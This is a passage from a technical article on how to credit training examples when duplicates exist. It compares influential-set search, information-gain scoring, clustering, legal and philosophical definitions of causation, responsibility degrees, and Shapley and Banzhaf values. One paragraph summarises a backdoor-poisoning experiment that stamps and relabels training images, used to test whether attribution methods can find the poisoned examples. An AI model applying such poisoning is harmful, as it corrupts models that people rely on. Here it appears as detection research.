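Their paper also gives exact definitions for several terms that statisticians had used loosely. A set has joint influence if its effect exceeds the sum of its members' single effects. For the ten copies, the excess is 0.198 − 0.010, or 0.188. An example is masked at size k if it belongs to the best set of that size while at least k examples outside the set have larger single effects. All ten copies are masked at size 10 because twenty minor examples have larger single effects. Greedy failure occurs when the greedy set has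 a smaller effect than the best set.

Konrad and Kuschnig tested their algorithm on problems small enough to check every possible set, using more than 10,000 simulated datasets per design. It matched the true optimum every time, while greedy selection sometimes fell short. They also reanalysed seven trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). In every trial, removing at most fifteen observations was enough to change the sign of the estimated effect. In the Mongolian trial, greedy removal made an early choice that it couldn't reverse, and its gap from the optimum kept growing. In the other trials, it usually came close to the best effect, but often with a different set of observations.

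That last result makes it harder to credit a whole set, because two sets with nearly the same effect can have different members. The size of the joint effect may be well established even when it is unclear which examples should get credit for it. The most influential set of one size also need not contain the most influential set of a smaller size. In the ridge data, the most influential single example is a minor one, but the most influential set of ten contains no minor examples. Whether an example belongs to the most influential set can therefore depend on the set's size.

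The exact method works when the effect of removing examples has the form W/G, as it does for a single coefficient in a linear regression. Konrad and Kuschnig say that nonlinear quantities may need approximations, so the method's guarantee doesn't cover a neural network's answer about a museum.

### Choosing examples by what they add

The methods above start with all the data and remove some. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) starts with no data and adds examples one at a time, so an example isn't masked by copies that haven't been added yet.

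They replace the trained network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similarly two inputs affect the network's output, using the gradients of that output. The information gain of a set is the fall in uncertainty about one prediction when the model trains on that set alone. Information loss is the rise in uncertainty when the set is missing from the full data. At each step the greedy version of information gain picks the example with the highest value of

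(covariance with the query)² / (σ² + the example's own variance)

where σ² is the assumed noise in a label. Both the covariance and the variance are those that remain after the examples already picked. This score equals the drop in the variance of the prediction.

If all the kernel values between the copies and the query are 1 and σ² is 0.1, the first copy scores 1/(0.1 + 1) = 0.909. This leaves a variance and a covariance of 1 − 1/1.1 = 0.0909, so a second copy scores 0.0909²/(0.1 + 0.0909) = 0.043. The two copies raised the prediction by these same amounts in the ridge example. With σ² = 1,000, the first copy scores 0.000999 and the second scores 0.000997. When the model assumes that every label is extremely noisy, a second copy is almost as informative as the first.

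The size of σ² determines whether the method picks anything else before it has picked all the copies. Suppose the query has a kernel value of 0.8 with each of ten copies and 0.6 with one document unrelated to the copies, meaning its kernel value with them is 0. At σ² = 0.1, the method first picks a copy, which scores 0.58. A second copy would then score only 0.028, while the unrelated document scores 0.33, so the method picks the document next. At σ² = 1,000, the method picks all ten copies first, because even the tenth scores 0.00063 and the document scores 0.00036.

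Tailor and colleagues tuned σ² on held-out data over a range from one millionth to one million, so the strength of the method's discount for copies depends on a setting chosen for task performance, as well as on the scale of the kernel. Tailor and colleagues also prove that information gain and information loss agree when σ² is very large. In that limit, both become sums of separate scores for each example, and the discount for copies disappears.

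Information loss has the same masking problem as leave-one-out. For ten copies with kernel value 1 and σ² = 0.1, removing one raises the uncertainty by 0.05 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), and removing all ten raises it by 2.3. Adding one copy to an empty training set lowers it by 1.2. Each copy's credit depends on the order of selection, because the first copy added receives most of the gain. The total for the set doesn't depend on the order, so the method is better suited to crediting sets than individual copies. The scores also ignore labels, so two copies of a photograph with opposite labels would count as equally informative.

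Tailor and colleagues stamped a small pattern on 1 per cent of a set of training images and relabelled them, so that the model misclassified new images with the pattern. Fifty stamped training images were responsible for the error on each test image. The greedy version of information loss ranked all fifty in its top fifty, information gain found 97 per cent of them, and an influence-function method found 6 per cent. A simple similarity search over the network's internal representations found 98.5 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that information loss and information gain can recognise a shared pattern, but not that they handle redundancy better than a similarity search.

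### Scoring by cluster

A developer could also group similar examples before scoring them. *SCARV* (2026) does this for rankings of text examples. It starts with scores from any existing method and a training set divided into non-overlapping clusters, where an example without near-duplicates has its own cluster. It then combines the scores in each cluster into a summary score and moves each member's score towards it. If three near-copies score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and the summary is their mean, all three scores move towards 0.5. Finally, it takes the median over several training runs.

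*SCARV* aims for a ranking that stays the same when the random seed changes, and doesn't claim to measure a new kind of value. Pooling individual scores can't recover a joint effect, since even their sum is only about 1 per cent of that effect in the original ridge example. To credit a cluster with its joint effect, a developer has to remove the whole cluster.

Pooling scores within clusters also did little by itself to make them more stable across runs. In one set of experiments with artificial near-duplicates, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.788 for the original scores and 0.786 after pooling. Averaging the original scores over five runs raised it to 0.947. Clusters helped more when only one or two training runs were available.

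### Where to draw the edge of a cluster

*SCARV* found clusters in a collection of question pairs in three ways: by overlap in weighted word counts, by similarity of sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), and by overlap in short strings of characters. These methods placed 2.6, 6.5 and 6.1 per cent of the examples, respectively, in clusters with at least one other member. The final ranking from loss-based scores had a stability of 0.948 with each method. Random clusters can also give stable rankings, so a developer can't use stability to choose a similarity threshold, and the paper recommends checking the quality of clusters separately.

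The threshold matters far more when the score comes from removing a cluster. Suppose three of the ten museum articles are rewrites that differ from the others in 15 per cent of their words, but the model learns the same thing from all ten. A cut-off of 10 per cent gives the developer a cluster of seven and, if the rewrites resemble one another, a cluster of three. In the original ridge example, removing the seven lowers the prediction by 0.022 and removing the three lowers it by 0.004. A cut-off of 20 per cent gives one cluster of ten, and removing it lowers the prediction by 0.990. A cluster that misses even one article gets a much lower score, because removing nine of the ten lowers the prediction by only 0.081.

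A threshold that is too loose causes a different error. If the cluster also includes ten articles about other museums, removing all twenty still stops the model from giving the date, so the group effect looks right. But an equal split gives half the credit to articles that never mention 1931.

When one copy is enough for the behaviour, a developer can use the loose threshold first and then trim the cluster. Starting from a model trained without any of the twenty articles, the developer retrains twenty times, adding back a different article alone each time. This avoids a search through subsets. Each of the ten real sources brings the prediction back to 0.909, and each of the others leaves it at 0. If the model needs five copies to learn the date, however, no single article restores the answer, and the developer would wrongly exclude all twenty.

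## Credit to each copy as one of several sufficient causes

If the other nine copies of the museum article were missing, any one copy would be enough to teach the model the date, and removing it would change the model's answer. Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists would therefore call every copy a cause of that answer, even though removing a single copy from the actual training set would not change it.

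Everyday explanations often credit each of several sufficient causes. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, imagine Alice, who got a tan after visiting both sunny Rome and a tanning salon. She would have been tanned without the salon, but people may still want to count it as a cause. Many theories of causation allow this because the tan would have depended on the salon if Alice hadn't gone to Rome.

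The view also rules out a bad excuse. Suppose all ten sites had printed the same false accusation and the model repeated it. Under leave-one-out credit, each site could say that the model would have repeated it anyway because of the other nine.

### Two fires that merge

Courts have faced the same problem. In Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway (1920), a fire that the plaintiff blamed on a railway engine merged with another fire, and his property burned. Under the usual "but for" test, an act is a cause only if the damage would not have happened without it. If either fire alone would have burned the property, neither counts as a cause under this test. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage.

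The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a more exact test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). The railway's fire, the dry ground and the wind were together enough to burn the property, but the ground and the wind alone were not, so the railway's fire is a cause. The other fire is also a cause, because it forms a similar set with the same ground and wind.

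The test resembles the INUS condition, which Mackie proposed in 1965. INUS stands for an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In Mackie's example, a short circuit sets a house on fire. The short circuit isn't sufficient by itself, because the fire also needs flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. The combination is sufficient, and the short circuit is a non-redundant part of it. The combination is unnecessary because something else could have set the house on fire.

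Each museum article is an INUS condition of the answer 1931. It teaches the date only in combination with a suitable model and enough training, and any of the nine other articles could take its place. Mackie wouldn't have called it a cause, because his 1965 account also required that no other sufficient combination was present, and here there were nine. That verdict fits his later view that the whole cluster is the cause. The NESS test allows other sufficient combinations to be present, so it counts all ten articles as causes. It still excludes a soup recipe, because any sufficient set that contains the recipe remains sufficient without it.

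In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) objects that the NESS test does not clearly define "sufficient". This matters for training because, if one copy teaches the date in six training runs out of ten, it is unclear whether that copy is sufficient. Halpern addresses this with a formal theory he had developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

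Halpern and Pearl describe a situation with variables and equations. For the ten copies, let C₁ to C₁₀ each be 1 if that copy is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. Let A be 1 if the model answers 1931. Since one copy is enough, the equation for A is

A = max(C₁, …, C₁₀)

Their original definition, from 2001, says that C₁ = 1 is a cause of A = 1 if it meets three conditions:

- Both are true. Copy 1 is in the training set and the model answers 1931.
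- The other variables can be set to values, possibly different from their actual ones, at which the answer depends on copy 1. At those values, A must be 0 without copy 1 and 1 with it. A must also stay at 1 if any variables on the path from copy 1 to the answer go back to their actual values.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous. This excludes combinations such as "copy 1 and the soup recipe".

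With the other nine variables set to 0, A is 0 if copy 1 is deleted and 1 if it is kept, so copy 1 is a cause. The same test shows that each of the other nine copies is a cause. The recipe fails the test because no setting of the ten variables makes the answer depend on it.

The original definition is too broad because it allows changes to other variables. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses an example by Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The original definition counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C hadn't.

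The same thing can happen with training data. Suppose one article says that the museum opened in the same year as the town's bridge, but no document gives the year of the bridge, so the model learns 1931 from the press release alone. The original definition would still count the bridge article as a cause, because the answer would depend on it if the training set included the bridge's year but not the press release.

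Halpern and Pearl's updated definition (2005) requires a candidate cause to remain sufficient when only some of the changes are made. If the press release is gone and the bridge's year is still missing, the bridge article doesn't produce the answer, so it isn't a cause. Each of the ten copies passes this stricter test, since one copy is sufficient whichever of the other nine are missing.

### One cause with ten parts

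In his 2015 paper, Halpern restricts the test further. While the candidate cause changes, the test can hold other variables at their actual values but can't give them new ones. When two rocks hit a window at the same instant, the older definitions count each throw as a cause, because they allow a test in which the other person didn't throw. The modified definition doesn't allow this, so neither throw passes alone. The two throws together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

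By the same reasoning, the ten copies together are one cause of the answer 1931. No smaller group qualifies, because any copy left in the training set is enough to produce that answer. This result matches Mackie's cluster. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones. All three definitions therefore agree on which of the ten articles were involved, but differ on whether each is a cause or part of a cause. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under his modified definition.

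In his view, it is arguably good that the older definitions call each of two sufficient events a cause, and also arguably good that the modified definition separates cases where either event would have been enough from cases where both were needed. If the model needed all ten copies to learn the date, each copy would be a cause by itself under the modified definition. The older definitions call each copy a cause whether the model needs one copy or ten.

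In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. The older definitions count the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival, because survival would have depended on it if the coffee had been poisoned. The modified definition counts it only as part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. Similarly, a training set might contain a correction of a rumour that no other document repeats. A developer can avoid crediting the correction or the bridge article by letting the test delete documents but not add them.

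### Degree of responsibility

If every copy is a cause, a copy in a group of a thousand has the same status as the only source of a fact. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(m + 1)

where m is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. An event that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

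Their main example is a vote between two candidates. If Mr. B wins 11–0, one voter changing sides does not change the result. If five others change sides first, the vote is 6–5 and each remaining supporter is decisive. Each of the eleven voters therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If Mr. B wins 6–5 from the start, no one else has to change sides first, so each of his six supporters has a degree of 1. The five voters on the losing side have a degree of 0. For a 1001–0 vote, the degree is 1/501.

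A museum article becomes decisive only after the other nine are removed, so m is 9 and each article's degree of responsibility is 1/10. With two copies it would be 1/2, and with a thousand, 1/1,000. In the step-function version, leave-one-out credit gives 0 to all of these copies and to the soup recipe. Degree of responsibility distinguishes the copies from the recipe and shows how many backups each copy has.

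Chockler and Halpern describe using such numbers to check software. Suppose a specification requires some condition to hold eventually, and it holds in three states of the program. Each state has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, which means the program would still meet the specification if the condition failed in any two of them. Low degrees can also be a sign that the specification is incomplete or that the program has redundant states. For the museum, a degree of 1/10 means the model would still give the date after any nine copies were deleted.

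The size of the smallest influential set also determines the highest degree of responsibility in the training data. Let m now be the size of the smallest set whose deletion ends a behaviour. Each member of that set becomes decisive once the other m − 1 are gone. No example can become decisive after fewer deletions, because those deletions plus the example itself would make a smaller set. The highest degree of responsibility is therefore 1/m. In the mouse gene data, 172 deletions reversed the sign of the slope, so at least one point had a degree of responsibility of 1/172 or more for that sign.

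Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, the degree of blame, when someone is uncertain about the facts. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, his expected responsibility given what he knew before firing. Similarly, if exactly one of ten articles contained the date and a developer didn't know which, each article would have an expected responsibility of 1/10, the same number as for ten copies. But deleting one article at random would remove the date one time in ten, whereas deleting one of ten copies would never remove it.

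### Rows in a database

In *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and Non-Answers*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) apply the measure to database rows, asking which ones caused a query to return a particular result. Suppose a table has ten rows, each recording that a different news site gives 1931 as the museum's opening year. A query that lists every year given by at least one site returns 1931.

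A row is a cause of this result if the result remains after some set of other rows, called a contingency set, is deleted, but disappears when the row is deleted too. The row's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of its smallest contingency set. Each of the ten rows needs the other nine as its contingency set, so each has a responsibility of 1/10. Meliou and colleagues also let the user mark some rows as fixed background, which can't be causes. For a missing result, they ask which absent rows would have produced it.

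Responsibility is harder to apply to training data than to rows in a database. One reason is that a database system can trace which rows produced a result by following the query's logic. Training has no comparable formula, so a developer has to retrain the model or estimate what retraining would do.

The queries that Meliou and colleagues study are also monotone, meaning that deleting a row can never add a result. Training isn't monotone. If one article wrongly gives 1934, deleting it may strengthen the correct answer, 1931. A deletion that weakens the answer in one training set may also strengthen it in another.

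The third difference is that a query either returns 1931 or doesn't, while a model assigns it a probability. Degree of responsibility needs a yes-or-no outcome, so the developer has to choose a cut-off. In the ridge example, c copies give a prediction of c/(c + 0.1). The table shows each copy's degree of responsibility for the prediction reaching different cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Copies needed | Deletions before a copy is decisive | Degree of responsibility of each copy | Sum over ten copies |
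|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 1/10 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 8 | 1/9 | 1.1 |
| 0.985 | 7 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The degree varies tenfold across the rows, although the model and the data are the same in each. A cut-off of 0.5 makes sense if the question is whether the model has learned the date at all. With a stricter outcome, such as a prediction of at least 0.99, each copy is necessary.

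Researchers have also used responsibility to explain the behaviour of trained neural networks. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) look for the obstacles that explain why a simulated car with a neural controller crashed. They describe earlier practical uses as limited to simple systems such as image classifiers, where the possible causes are pixels. In both settings, researchers change a trained network's inputs and run it again. When the possible causes are training examples, the same test requires a new training run, and usually several because of noise.

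### Totals above one

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to the effect. They sum to 11/6 (about 1.8) in the 11–0 vote and to 6 in the 6–5 vote. For the ten copies, they sum to 1 when one copy is enough, but in the table the total rises to as much as 10 with a stricter cut-off.

If deleting some set of examples ends the behaviour, the degrees of responsibility total at least 1. Each of the m examples in the smallest such set has a degree of 1/m, so these alone sum to 1, and any other causes add to the total. Leave-one-out credit, by contrast, can total less than 1.

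A defender can reply, as with leave-one-out effects, that the degree was never meant to be a share. A developer can use it to judge how well protected a behaviour is against deletions, but it doesn't help someone divide a payment among the ten sites. Dividing each degree by the total would give shares that add up to one, but those shares would no longer show how far each example is from being decisive. Each winning voter would get 1/11 in the 11–0 vote and 1/6 in the 6–5 vote, a much smaller gap than the original one between 1/6 and 1.

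### Finding the smallest set of changes

To compute an example's degree of responsibility, a developer has to find the smallest set of changes that makes the example decisive. Chockler and Halpern prove that this is hard in general, even when every variable has only two values. Their algorithm does a binary search on the number of changes. The search takes few steps, but each step involves a problem with no known fast general method.

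Later work has reduced the computation needed. Halpern proves that causes are easier to check under his modified definition than under either older one. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, give an algorithm that finds every cause of an outcome under the modified definition. The computation still grows exponentially in the worst case, and they show that the algorithm is practical for models of up to 15 variables. A training set of a million documents is far beyond that size.

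The ten copies are much easier because they are interchangeable. A developer who has found them only needs to know how many the model requires. If extra copies never weaken the answer and nothing else teaches the date, a binary search over the number of copies takes about four tests, each with enough training runs to average out the noise.

Partial evidence also gives a lower bound on responsibility. If the model loses the date when ten articles are missing and recovers it when one of them returns, that article's degree of responsibility is at least 1/10. Showing that it is no higher would require ruling out every smaller contingency set, so a developer who stops searching early may report too little responsibility but not too much.

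Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the search with an average. Their method samples many sets of causes and of variables to hold fixed, then scores a candidate by the weighted share of samples that show the outcome depends on it. They warn that a candidate can score low when only a rare set shows this dependence. Large groups of copies are a clear example, because random deletion rarely removes all the other copies at once.

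### Choosing the variables

The verdicts also depend on which variables the causal model includes. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. If the model has variables only for the lightning, the match and the fire, his modified definition counts the lightning and the match together as a single cause. If it also has variables for whether the fire started by lightning alone, by the match alone or by both, the lightning and the match are each a cause. This is because the definition allows "lightning alone" and "match alone" to be held at their actual value of 0, so removing either the lightning or the match prevents the fire.

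The result is more lopsided if the model's only extra variable records whether the match started the fire without lightning. Holding that variable at 0 makes the lightning a cause, while the match isn't even part of one. Halpern defends this result by arguing that someone who includes only that variable has shown an interest in whether the lightning was responsible. This defence is less convincing for two identical articles in the same training step, since nothing about the articles could justify asking about only one.

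The result also depends on which changes the test allows. In another example from the same paper, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under the older definitions, B is a cause if A could have dumped an amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a similar example with votes. A voter with a single vote can have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 alongside a voter with 1,000, if the larger voter can split those votes evenly. For training data, the corresponding choice is whether the test allows shortening a long document or only deleting it whole.

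In a 17–2 vote, none of the losing side's voters is a cause of the victory. Halpern points out that under the older definitions, adding a third candidate who receives no votes makes them causes. If eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, the vote would have been 9–2–8, and one losing voter switching to the third candidate would then have produced a tie. Similarly, if the test may replace articles with new ones that give other years, an article that wrongly says 1934 can count as a cause of the answer 1931. Under the modified definition, the losing voters are not causes.

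These choices affect other theories of causation as well. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) notes that causation in particular cases has been hard to define and that rival definitions are hard to evaluate objectively. He bases his own definition on how causal claims help people learn or communicate a causal model, rather than on intuitions about examples. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition right, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

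A developer can test some of what philosophers have to stipulate by retraining the model without a given set of documents and checking whether it still gives the answer. The developer still has to choose the unit of credit. Suppose one agency supplied eight of the ten copies and two others supplied one each. With a variable for each article, every article has a degree of 1/10, and the degrees of the largest agency's articles sum to 8/10. With a variable for each agency, every agency has a degree of 1/3.

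## Equal shares by averaging over subsets

Suppose a developer decides to pay the ten news sites for teaching the model that the museum opened in 1931. A fair division seems to require that identical articles get identical shares and that the shares add up to the whole effect. None of the rules described so far guarantees both, but a 1953 rule from game theory does.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised the rule for players who earn something together and must split it. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe how Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied it to machine learning, with training examples as the players.

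Imagine adding the training examples to an empty set one at a time, in random order, and crediting each with its marginal contribution at the moment it joins. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For n training examples, this works out to

φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other examples, |S| is the number of examples in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Dividing by this number gives every subset size the same total weight.

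If one copy is enough to teach the date, a copy raises v from 0 to 1 when it joins before the other nine, and otherwise adds nothing. Each of the ten is equally likely to come first, so each has a Shapley value of 1/10. Other documents in the training set don't change this, because they don't affect which copy comes first.

Shapley proved that only one rule has all four of the following properties, as Wang and Jia (2022) set out in *Data Banzhaf*:

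- Dummy player: an example that adds the same amount c to every subset gets c. A soup recipe, which adds nothing to any subset, gets 0.
- Symmetry: two examples that add the same amount to every subset get the same value.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two other value functions, an example's value for v is the sum of its values for those two.
- Efficiency: the values of all the examples add up to v(D), provided that v is 0 for an empty training set.

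These properties determine the ten copies' values without any averaging. The recipe and every other irrelevant document get 0, the copies get equal values, and the total is 1, so each copy gets 1/10. The same reasoning applies to the ridge example, in which the copies together bring the prediction to 0.990. Each copy gets 0.099, about 90 times its leave-one-out effect.

The copies don't always share all the credit. Suppose the ten articles say only that the museum opened in the same year as the town's bridge, and a single document gives the year of the bridge. The model needs the bridge document and at least one article. An article earns credit only in orders where it comes after the bridge document and before the other nine articles, which is 1 order in 110. The ten articles get 1/11 between them and the bridge document gets 10/11, although deleting all ten articles would make the model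 lose the answer, as would deleting the bridge document. If the developer counts the ten articles as one player, that player and the bridge document get 1/2 each. Like degrees of responsibility, Shapley values depend on the chosen unit.

### The Banzhaf value

John Banzhaf proposed a different average in the 1960s. It gives every subset of the other examples the same weight, whatever its size:

β(i) = (1/2^(n − 1)) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

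The nine other copies have 2⁹ = 512 subsets, and a copy adds value only to the empty subset. Each copy's Banzhaf value is therefore 1/512, or about 0.002. The ten values add up to about 0.02 rather than 1, so the Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency, but it does satisfy the other three properties.

Rules that keep those three are called semivalues. Each is a weighted average of marginal contributions in which the weight depends only on the size of the subset. Leave-one-out credit is a semivalue with all its weight on the largest subset. Every semivalue therefore gives identical copies identical credit, even if that credit is 0. The shares are guaranteed to add up to the total value only if the rule also satisfies efficiency.

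The table returns to the five ways in which v might depend on c, the number of copies present.

| How v depends on c | Shapley value of each copy | Banzhaf value of each copy | Sum of ten Banzhaf values | Shapley interaction of two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy is enough | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.02 | −0.11 |
| Five copies are enough | 0.1 | 0.246 | 2.46 | 0 |
| Each copy closes half the remaining gap | 0.1 | 0.038 | 0.38 | −0.06 |
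| Each copy adds a tenth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| All ten copies are needed | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The Shapley value is the same in every row, so it can't show whether the copies are backups for one another or all indispensable. The Shapley interaction index in the last column, which Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute to Grabisch and Roubens, can show this, at least at the extremes. It averages how much two examples add together beyond the sum of what each adds alone, so it is negative when they are redundant and positive when each depends on the other. For interchangeable copies, the index equals the effect of the last copy minus the effect of the first, divided by 9. It is therefore 0 when five copies are enough, since neither the first nor the last copy has any effect.

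Wang and Jia report an argument by Kwon and Zou that efficiency isn't essential in machine learning. Model accuracy is rarely money, so the values don't need to add up to it, and many uses need only a ranking, which multiplying all the values by a positive constant wouldn't change. But switching from Shapley to Banzhaf values can change how redundant examples rank, because one isn't a constant multiple of the other. Suppose v also rewards a second fact, and a unique document adds 0.05 to v whatever else is present. Its value is 0.05 under both rules. Each museum article ranks above it with a Shapley value of 0.1 and below it with a Banzhaf value of 0.002.

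The main argument for the Banzhaf value is that it ranks examples more consistently when training is noisy. Wang and Jia scored 20 images from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The rank correlation between runs averaged 0.001 for leave-one-out effects, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. They also proved that, among all semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest worst-case error in v before two clearly different examples swap places in the ranking.

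Wang and Jia explain that a rule that puts a lot of weight on a few subsets is sensitive to errors in measuring those subsets. With ten examples, the Shapley value puts a tenth of its weight on the empty set, while the Banzhaf value puts 1/512 there. If all ten examples are copies, adding one has an effect only when the subset is empty. The weight that lets the Shapley value credit the copies therefore also makes it sensitive to noise. The Banzhaf value did better overall in Wang and Jia's tests on finding mislabelled images and reweighting training data, but they didn't test duplicates.

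### Training on random subsets

In practice, researchers estimate such averages by training many models on random subsets. Suppose each training example stays in a subset with probability p, and the data contain k copies of a document, any one of which is enough for the behaviour. Adding one copy to a random subset of the rest changes the behaviour only if the other k − 1 copies are all missing. Each is missing with probability 1 − p, so the average effect of a copy is

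(1 − p)^(k − 1)

The Banzhaf value is the case p = 1/2, and the leave-one-out effect is the limit as p approaches 1. The Shapley value is the average over all values of p. If each example arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, the examples arrive in a random order, as the Shapley value requires. When an example arrives at time p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p. The average of (1 − p)^(k − 1) over all p between 0 and 1 is 1/k.

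| Copies k | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 (Banzhaf) | p = 0.7 | Average over all p (Shapley) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0.1 |

An example with no copies scores 1 whatever fraction of the data the models train on. Five identical examples score 0.66 each when models train on a tenth of the data, but almost nothing when they train on 70 per cent. However, training on a tenth of the data makes the five scores add up to 3.3, although the examples' joint effect is only 1.

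Lower rates also don't suit every behaviour. If the model needs five of ten copies to learn the date, a copy matters only when exactly four others are present. Its average effect is 0.007 at p = 0.1, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.07 at p = 0.7. At the lowest rate, the subsets rarely contain enough copies.

### Memorization at a sampling rate of 70 per cent

Feldman and Zhang used a high sampling rate in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 4,000 models on random 70 per cent subsets of CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on subsets of ImageNet, a much larger image collection. An image's memorization score is the accuracy on that image among models that trained on it, minus the accuracy among models that didn't. Every model counts towards the score of every image, so the number of models doesn't have to grow with the dataset.

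Feldman and Zhang chose subsets of 70 per cent of the training data as a compromise. Larger subsets would have approximated leave-one-out effects better but left fewer models trained without each image. They then looked for training images with a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on some test image.

In the idealized case, each of two exact copies scores 0.3 and passes both thresholds, while each of three copies scores 0.09 and fails both. On ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images that at least one training image strongly influenced, and 1,298 of these had only one such training image. They take this as support for the theory that networks memorize rare examples because those examples are the only ones of their kind. The sampling rate probably explains part of the pattern, because a test image with three equally good matches in the training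 data would tend not to be among these 1,462.

They also remark that at a sampling rate of 50 per cent their measure would be closely related to the Shapley value, because most random subsets contain about half the data. But averaging over equally weighted subsets gives the Banzhaf value. The two values may differ little for unusual, unique images, but for one of ten copies the Shapley value is 0.1 and the Banzhaf value is about 0.002.

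### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, varied the sampling rate. A datamodel is a linear regression that predicts how a trained network will do on one target image from which training images the network saw. Each training image's coefficient serves as its credit. For CIFAR-10, they trained 1.5 million networks on 10 per cent subsets, 300,000 on 50 per cent subsets, and others on 20 and 75 per cent subsets. They prove that, at 50 per cent and with enough networks, an ordinary least-squares datamodel matches Feldman and Zhang's kind of estimate up to a scaling factor.

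For one target image, the 10 per cent datamodel gave its largest coefficients to a set of near-duplicates that the 50 per cent datamodel missed. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to masking in the larger subsets. Smaller subsets sometimes lack the whole group, so the group's effect shows up and the regression spreads it over the members. They say they lack a precise theory of the sampling rate, but for exact copies (1 − p)^(k − 1) provides one.

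For other target images, the 50 per cent datamodel found similar images that the 10 per cent one missed. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that when only a few training images support a prediction, small subsets leave out so much else that the regression can't isolate those images. This can happen in the bridge example, where an article matters only if the bridge document is also present, so its average effect is p(1 − p)^(k − 1). For two articles, this is 0.09 at p = 0.1 and 0.25 at p = 0.5.

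Their choice of output may reduce masking too. They recorded the network's margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, instead of whether the network was right. Accuracy on an image can't rise above 100 per cent, but the margin may keep growing as the network sees more copies, so each copy may still have some effect.

In practice, datamodels have identified influential groups. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen for that test image made the network misclassify it. But a linear datamodel predicts a group's effect by adding up its members' coefficients, so it has trouble with exact copies at any fixed sampling rate p. In the idealized case, the coefficients of five copies would predict a joint effect of 0.31 at p = 0.5 and 3.3 at p = 0.1, when the true effect is 1.

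### Near-duplicates without a cut-off

The averages so far are over subsets of a fixed training set. If an eleventh site reprints the press release, every article's Shapley value falls from 1/10 to 1/11. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, object that a seller's price for an example might then mean nothing to a buyer with different data. They define an example's distributional Shapley value as its average Shapley value in datasets made up of that example and m − 1 random draws from the data distribution. They prove that this equals the example's average marginal contribution to a random sample whose size is equally likely to be any number from 0 to m − 1.

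Suppose 1 per cent of documents in the distribution contain the museum's date, and m is 1,000. The probability that a sample of s documents lacks the date is 0.99^s. Averaging this over s from 0 to 999 gives 0.1, the same as the Shapley value of one copy among ten. But ten is now the expected number of copies in 1,000 documents, so adding another reprint to a particular dataset doesn't change the value.

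Ghorbani and colleagues also prove that similar examples get similar values. They assume that swapping one example for another never changes v by more than a constant times the distance between them, where the constant may shrink as the dataset grows. The two examples' values then differ by at most the average of these constants times that distance. A developer who uses this rule doesn't have to decide whether a rewrite that changes 15 per cent of the words belongs to the same cluster as the original.

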